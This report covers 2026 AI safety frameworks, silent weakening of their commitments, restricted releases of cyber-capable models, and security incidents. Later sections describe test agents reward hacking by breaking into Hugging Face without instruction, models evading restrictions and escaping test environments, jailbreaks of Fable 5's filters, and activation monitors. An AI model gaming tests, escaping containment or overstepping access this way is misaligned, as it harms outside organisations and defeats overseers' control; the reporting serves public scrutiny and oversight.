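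Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
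| Measuring risks against limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is more informative than the scores. A developer could argue that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the low ceiling for measuring risks supports this. A median of 20% for governance is much harder to excuse, because other developers have already written down better arrangements. The median score for naming an executive responsible for risk was zero, although this requires no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for giving internal auditors a role.

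All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Most also scored near zero for looking for dangers they had not anticipated. The researchers judged the plans for loss of control especially thin, because companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Companies said only that they "may consider" many of the most important steps, such as a pause.

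Three of the six researchers had helped write the standard they used to score the companies, so the percentages partly measure how far developers share SaferAI's view of good practice. The study also scored written commitments, not conduct, so a company could score lower or higher than its conduct deserved depending on how well its document was drafted. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. They conclude that the frameworks may be useful to the companies but give outsiders little basis for holding the companies to account.

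### How to count a change that nobody mentioned

A score describes a framework at a single point in time. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions, and complained that without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, took up this problem by measuring how frameworks changed between versions.

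He collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that he could retrieve and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, tracing 710 commitments. He looked for each older commitment's counterpart in the newer version, then for commitments that were new. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was (for example, by replacing "must" with "may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Rewording that changed none of these was not material.

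He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. In April 2026, for example, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated this in its changelog, so Zhu counted the change as announced.

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. It described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence" without saying that the reviews would be rarer, so the change was only partly announced. Under a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 version, many models derived from a weaker one, for instance by further training, don't need additional safety measures. OpenAI did not mention the footnote in any of the twelve items in its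 changelog, so Zhu counted the change as silent.

He defined the silent revision rate in two ways. The strict rate adds the silent and partly announced changes and divides them by all material changes. The lenient rate counts only the silent ones:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate counts only the 27 that were not announced at all, which gives 31%.

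| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
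| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions. When it replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general reference to acceptable risk in June 2026, readers had to find this out by comparing the documents. Zhu leaves xAI out of the rates, which is kind to the industry as a whole. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

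### What a long explanation can leave out

Anthropic disclosed the main change in version 3.0, the end of its old promise to pause. Its published account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, the longest in the study. But the account did not mention that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments to audit its security to a separate compliance document and made them vaguer.

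Anthropic's announcement described other changes only in part. It gave the schedule for the company's new Risk Reports but left out that a fourfold increase in effective compute would no longer trigger a full assessment. The two rules are not equivalent, because a model can improve a great deal in the six months that may pass between reports.

Longer accounts of a revision were evidently not always more complete. Across the eight revisions, the number of separate items in a company's account predicted how much it disclosed better than the number of words did, though eight cases are too few to establish this firmly. Long explanations and itemised lists also did not differ reliably in how much they disclosed.

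The surest way to see what changed in a revised framework is a redline, a copy with every change marked. Anthropic published one for five of its smaller revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu examined the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, to see what difference a redline makes. The redline marked all five material changes. Someone who read only Anthropic's accompanying summaries would have missed two of them or been unsure what had changed. Even with a redline, readers must work out for themselves which changes matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the framework.

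Companies sometimes changed a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same address or under the same version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from the sentence that defined which models its framework covered. The framework kept its version number but stopped covering models that only equalled the best existing ones.

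### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Companies repeatedly removed numbers from their rules about thresholds. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the first level for AI research if people could use it, or had used it, to speed up AI development so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed the ending to "from historical rates". Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels, and Zhu counted the change as partly announced.

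Under the old wording, outsiders could estimate the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, compare it with the present pace and object if Google ignored a doubling. The new wording lets Google choose the period. If it compares the present with the previous two years, when progress may already have sped up, the same pace will look like a much smaller increase.

Google changed the rule itself when it removed the dates. It could fairly argue that "2x" was only an example and never binding, and Zhu's method treats a change to an example as immaterial if the rule stays the same.

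Another change to the same sentence may matter more. The old level applied if a model "can or has been used" to speed up research in this way, while the new one applies only if it "has been used". A model therefore reaches the new level only after it has sped up research, which is late for a threshold meant to prompt precautions. Google's alert thresholds trigger earlier and may partly make up for this delay.

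### Most changes weaken a commitment

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out, so no single company is responsible for the pattern.

The 75% figure is the share of changes coded as weakenings, excluding the 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's revision. It does not measure how much weaker the frameworks became or show that each became weaker overall. If the added commitments are included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Zhu also coded a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the figure from 75% to 70%.

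The count also gives every change the same weight. Anthropic's decision to drop a promise to delete dangerous model weights counts as one weakening, and so does Microsoft's less frequent review. A company could weaken ten minor procedures, add one excellent safeguard and score badly.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons involve very few changes. OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings, and Anthropic's version 3.0 contained only four.

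On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unmentioned. Companies therefore seem to mention the general area of a change about as often when they weaken a commitment as when they strengthen one, but they are less likely to state the direction of a weakening. For example, a company might write "we adjusted our schedule" rather than "we will check less often".

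Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to conceal a change, and his evidence could not show intent. He suggests that the people who write a changelog may describe the themes they worked on and overlook individual sentences. The idea comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that specialisation kept every part of NASA from seeing the whole problem. This would explain why companies' accounts of their revisions are incomplete, but not why they are more likely to leave out changes that weaken a framework. To explain that, Zhu cites research on organisations that show outsiders good rules but behave differently. He also acknowledges a more innocent explanation, that staff may be proud of the new measures and write about those.

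### Language models as coders

The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient one, which should not carry much weight. A version of Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually. When further runs of the model produced different codes from his, he re-examined 249 rows and moved many from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate barely changed, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

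Zhu was the only human coder, and he also wrote the rules and held the hypothesis. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows and agreed well with him about which changes were material and which were weakenings. They agreed less with him about what companies had announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

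Agreement between similar models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models may make the same mistakes. All of the models came from Anthropic, whose policy was one of the documents studied. Nothing suggests that this favoured the company, which did no better than average on version 3.0, but using human coders would remove the doubt. Zhu published the texts, his decisions and the quotations supporting them so that others can check his work.

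The result also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the company announced any change in it, the strict rate drops to 49%. Nobody has made a similar count for other industries, so it is impossible to say whether AI companies are unusually poor at explaining their revisions. Readers can still check individual examples without relying on these statistics, for instance by comparing the two versions of Google's threshold.

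### What the law requires of a revision

This matters more now that frameworks are no longer only voluntary. Governments have written them into law, mostly by requiring companies to produce a framework and follow it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it in the EU's AI Act are binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and reassess their frameworks at least once a year. When they update a framework, they must describe how and why it changed and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

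California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

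New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same text, according to Zhang and colleagues. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents.

The European and Californian rules both call for a company to explain its revision but not to list each commitment that changed, so a general statement that procedures have become more flexible could satisfy either. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but the rates give no sign that it helped.

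Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take very little work, since the company already has both versions. The AI Office could make the comparison itself, because signatories send it each new framework.

SB 53 has a deeper weakness that a perfect changelog would not fix. It requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds but lets the company decide how strict they are. A developer therefore risks more fines if its commitments are precise than if they are vague, and it can lower that risk by revising them. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about one ambiguous requirement, and OpenAI could most easily prevent another such dispute by deleting that requirement.

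Audits, which Illinois has written into law, check whether a company does what it has promised. But an auditor who sees only the current framework will use it as the standard even if earlier revisions weakened it, so a company could pass every audit while reducing its commitments between them.

### When a company should change its rules

Developers have a good reason to revise their frameworks. In 2023 nobody had much experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and some of the early rules turned out badly. Anthropic could not calculate the safety margin it had promised, and OpenAI was right to stop treating a model's refusals as proof of low risk. Making companies keep such rules forever would reward those that had promised nothing. Bengio and colleagues write that voluntary frameworks may be easier to adapt and that their variety may reveal which approaches work best.

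Learning might even explain why so many changes weaken the frameworks. A company that writes its first framework when its models are far from any threshold does not yet know what keeping its promises will require. As the models improve, it discovers which promises are wasteful or impossible and changes those. Meta's original refusal to release any high-risk model, for example, was stricter than OpenAI's rule, which allows a release with sufficient safeguards. Meta may have decided that good filters could make such a release safe.

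However, commercial pressure would produce the same pattern, because companies also have a reason to change a commitment when a valuable model is about to breach it, and the totals cannot show which explanation is right. If companies gave a written reason for each change, outsiders could better judge whether they had learned something about the danger or only found the commitment expensive to keep. Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, which is some evidence of learning and shows that a revision made under competition need not be a retreat.

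Other observers still see a retreat. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the Future of Life Institute's latest grades for nine companies, assigned by seven outside reviewers. The companies did worst on preparing for the loss of control over very capable systems. The institute has campaigned for years for strong action against such risks, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, so its grades are not neutral evidence. But they agree with Zhu's count, which used a different method.

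The defence of revision also justifies only changing a rule, not leaving the change out of the changelog. In Seoul, the companies themselves had promised to be open about how their approaches evolved and why.

A company can also revise a rule just before it has to obey it, as Anthropic did with its security standard for Claude Opus 4. California gives companies 30 days after a change to publish their justification, so a developer could loosen a threshold and release a model under it weeks before explaining why. A simple remedy would be to judge every model by the framework in force when its training began. Companies could still revise their frameworks as they learn, but the changes would apply only to later models.

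## Limited releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, although none of the company's written rules required it to do so. Five months later, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under its framework because of the same skill. Both companies gave defenders access to the strongest abilities first, hoping defenders would repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

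### What Anthropic found and who got the model

Before announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic spent several weeks using it to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In many cases it also wrote an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

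One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. The maintainers have fixed all of these. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

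In the model's system card, Anthropic said that these abilities could speed up attacks if everybody had them, so it would not make the model generally available. Eleven launch partners received it: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for security work, such as scanning their own and open-source code or testing whether they could break into their own systems.

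Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The company reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and it was adding about 150 organisations.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company deserves credit for going beyond its rules, but its policy for catastrophic risks did not restrict the release it was most worried about.

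Because the restriction on Mythos Preview didn't come from a rule, it also had no fixed end. Anthropic planned to develop better filters, try them on a less dangerous Opus model, and eventually offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone. Its announcement included no test that the filters would have to pass first.

### The British tests

Independent tests matter here because a company also advertises its product by calling it too dangerous to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for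 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The simulated network was an easier target than a well-run real one. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. The model failed at "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

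AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, three extra successes could be luck, although the newer version did better on both.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the advance was not limited to one family of models. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI summarised the arguments of sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe.

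That comparison weakens the impression that Anthropic's model was uniquely dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards against cyberattacks, and a few weeks without incident cannot rule out a rare disaster.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. According to their joint system card, they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra filters that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant ones removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards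 insufficient to selling a public version.

The arrangement relies more on filtering requests than on selecting customers. To use Mythos Preview, an attacker had to get into the programme or steal the model, whereas an attacker with a Fable 5 subscription already had access to the dangerous model and needed only to get past its filters.

Anthropic prepared for this by doubling the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. It also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unblocks only requests within this margin, which are mostly harmless. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this had a real cost for its business.

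On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

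Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the trick was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

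Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. This is a good reply to the fear that the trick had unlocked Mythos-level skill, and outsiders can check it because the models are public. But in 2023 Anthropic had left other companies' models out of its measure of danger. It now proposes to rate a jailbreak partly by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, including other AI models. It would also consider how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

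The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before broad release.

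Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Fable 5.1 routes risky requests to Opus models, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted defenders and researchers.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first restricted Astra, a model still in development, under its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI took these steps without being certain they were required, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

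By 1 September OpenAI was sure enough to classify Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. But those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

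OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. In the browser test, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system test, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary account.

One of the two conditions for the Critical level refers to "many" well-defended systems. A browser and an operating system are arguably not many, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously. However, in the same post that classified Astra as Critical, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI also declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Its framework includes no figure that outsiders could use to check whether the safeguards are sufficient.

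The company did publish some evidence from its jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would launch attacks that no user had asked for. It gave them very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model that behaves well in one simulation may not behave well elsewhere.

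The release began on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could use Astra for common defensive tasks, while only certain partners got its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to offer those functions to a small group of testers first, then extend them through a further tier, Daybreak Blue.

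Other customers got a version that might interrupt innocent work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the API would stop.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with the restricted release of Mythos. Fable 5 is a closer parallel, because most paying customers got Astra within days, missing mainly its dangerous functions. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI also charged the same price as Anthropic did for Fable 5: $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes.

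### What had changed since GPT-2

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, its warning was mostly conjecture about how people might use machine-written text. The 2026 warnings were based on working attacks, which made them easier to check. The maintainers of OpenBSD can confirm that a flaw exists, but nobody could confirm in advance that people would use GPT-2 to flood the internet with fake news. AISI had also tested Mythos Preview independently, while the evidence OpenAI published for Astra's Critical rating came from its own tests.

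The delay also had a clearer purpose than GPT-2's staged release. Four institutions studied GPT-2 during that release, but they could do little to protect the public from it beyond improving detectors. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation can use Mythos Preview to repair software that billions of people depend on, including people who will never have access to the model.

Unlike GPT-2, a research project with no sales to lose, Mythos Preview was a finished product that customers would have paid for. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model while competitors sold theirs, which is closer to a costly proof of sincerity than anything the companies did in 2023. But Anthropic would still earn money from partners, who after the free credits would pay $25 and $125 per million tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. The restriction also brought the company a great deal of attention.

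OpenAI's restriction of Astra is weaker evidence of this kind. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it was selling most of Astra's capabilities within a month of the first warning.

Neither company released its model's weights, so both could still withdraw access. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly a company can withdraw even a very widely used service. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 after November 2019, when it published the full model's weights.

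### How much time a restriction buys

Holding a model back helps only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the most worrying alternative because users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

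The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

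Adding these gaps to the two companies' dates shows when an equally capable open model would appear:

| Closed model | With a gap of 4 to 7 months | With the 2025 gap of 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced 7 April 2026 | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rollout from 3 September 2026 | 3 January to 3 April 2027 | 3 March to 3 July 2027 |

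The calculation assumes that the gap will persist, but AISI warns that its estimate does not predict that it will. The estimate compares open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. Open developers may need longer to repeat such a jump. But the gap had been narrowing, and AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open models can do. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave a similar figure of five to seven months.

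If the shorter gap held, Glasswing's first partners had four to seven months from the announcement, plus a few weeks for those who had started early. That is enough time to find a great many flaws, and the partners did, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Large software companies can often do this within weeks, while a hospital with old equipment may not manage it in seven months.

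Open models may also make attacks cheap. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models at long attacks, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with it. It occasionally refused requests, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request.

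The restriction accounted for only part of this head start. Open developers would have needed months to catch up even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April with the filters it had then. The restriction added protection against people who would have got past those filters in the meantime. That protection probably mattered a lot in April, when Anthropic thought its filters were inadequate, and less by June, when it had better ones.

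### Who chooses the defenders

A restricted release also gives a private company power over who can defend themselves. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, questioned who governs a coalition whose members compete with each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do compete, although the non-profit Linux Foundation, another member, hardly does. The three companies got a powerful tool that their smaller competitors could not buy, and Anthropic alone decided who got access.

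Anthropic can reply that it chose partners whose fixes protect everyone else. It also gave access to about 150 more organisations, supported open-source maintainers and promised to publish what it learned. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. On 6 October it expanded its verification programme so that security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. OpenAI promised to expand defenders' access through Daybreak and said it wanted the benefits of AI to be widely available.

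These replies address the complaint about the number of defenders better than the complaint about who chooses them. The companies still set the conditions and judge the applications. After the export order, the US government also helped decide who got access. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. A foreign bank may have to wait longer for help than an American one that runs the same vulnerable software.

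The programmer Simon Willison had no access to Mythos Preview but accepted the restriction. He thought the security risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". That seems right for a few months, but a permanent restriction would need someone other than the seller to decide who gets access.

### The model inside the company

Restricting which customers can use a model does not limit what it might do while the developer's own staff are using it. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for widespread internal use. Six weeks later, it told the public that the model was too dangerous for general release.

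Before using Claude Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. In a separate risk report, Anthropic considered how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. It judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. Still, a day is a short time to examine such a capable model, and Anthropic admitted that it found problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally. It later promised to give the government early access before a broad release, but its own staff can still use a model before the government does.

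OpenAI's answer is stronger, partly because it came after the attack on Hugging Face. The company acknowledged that a misaligned Astra could cause harm during internal development as well as after release, and it applied safeguards at both stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, a substantial amount for a company that is always short of computers.

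Under the August version of this system, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model that can break into a computer on its own could do a lot of damage in that hour. By September, OpenAI said that monitors for the public version of Astra could stop suspicious activity automatically, and that they resembled the ones it used internally.

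## The security incidents and training pauses of 2026

The worst incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, which the limits on who could use Mythos Preview and Astra did not cover. Models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real outside systems without permission. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, although no person had told them to.

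The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and went looking for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was behind most of the intrusion. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents had already got an answer by cheating but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their method. This kind of reward hacking, which researchers had described in 2016 using the example of a cleaning robot, had led to a break-in at another company. Some agents read what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to join.

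Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as Free Press Journal noted. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April. In August OpenAI reported further cases in which its models had accessed the public internet during tests run by outsiders, including AISI, which had deliberately allowed it. In those tests, as in the Hugging Face case, the models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, because the testers wanted to measure what they could do.

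### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI stopped or held back work five times between the spring and the end of September. Anthropic announced its halts on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Response | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed 20 July | The model got around restrictions during internal use | Employees' access to it | Not published, but limited access was back several weeks before the disclosure | New tests, further training and monitoring of whole sessions |
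| OpenAI's August pause, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking skill | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | That run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for its training environment |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attempts to break out of the new environments, and repairs |
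| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Poor results on alignment tests | Its planned October release | Still held back on 18 November | None for this version, though OpenAI hopes to train its base model further |
| Anthropic's halts, announced 31 August | Breaches during its own tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unclear |

Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations was a sensible way to prevent another accident, but such evaluations also provide evidence about the models. AISI's tests on simulated networks had been the best independent check on Mythos Preview. If a halt includes outside testers, the public has to rely on the developer's claims until it ends.

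### The model that would not give up

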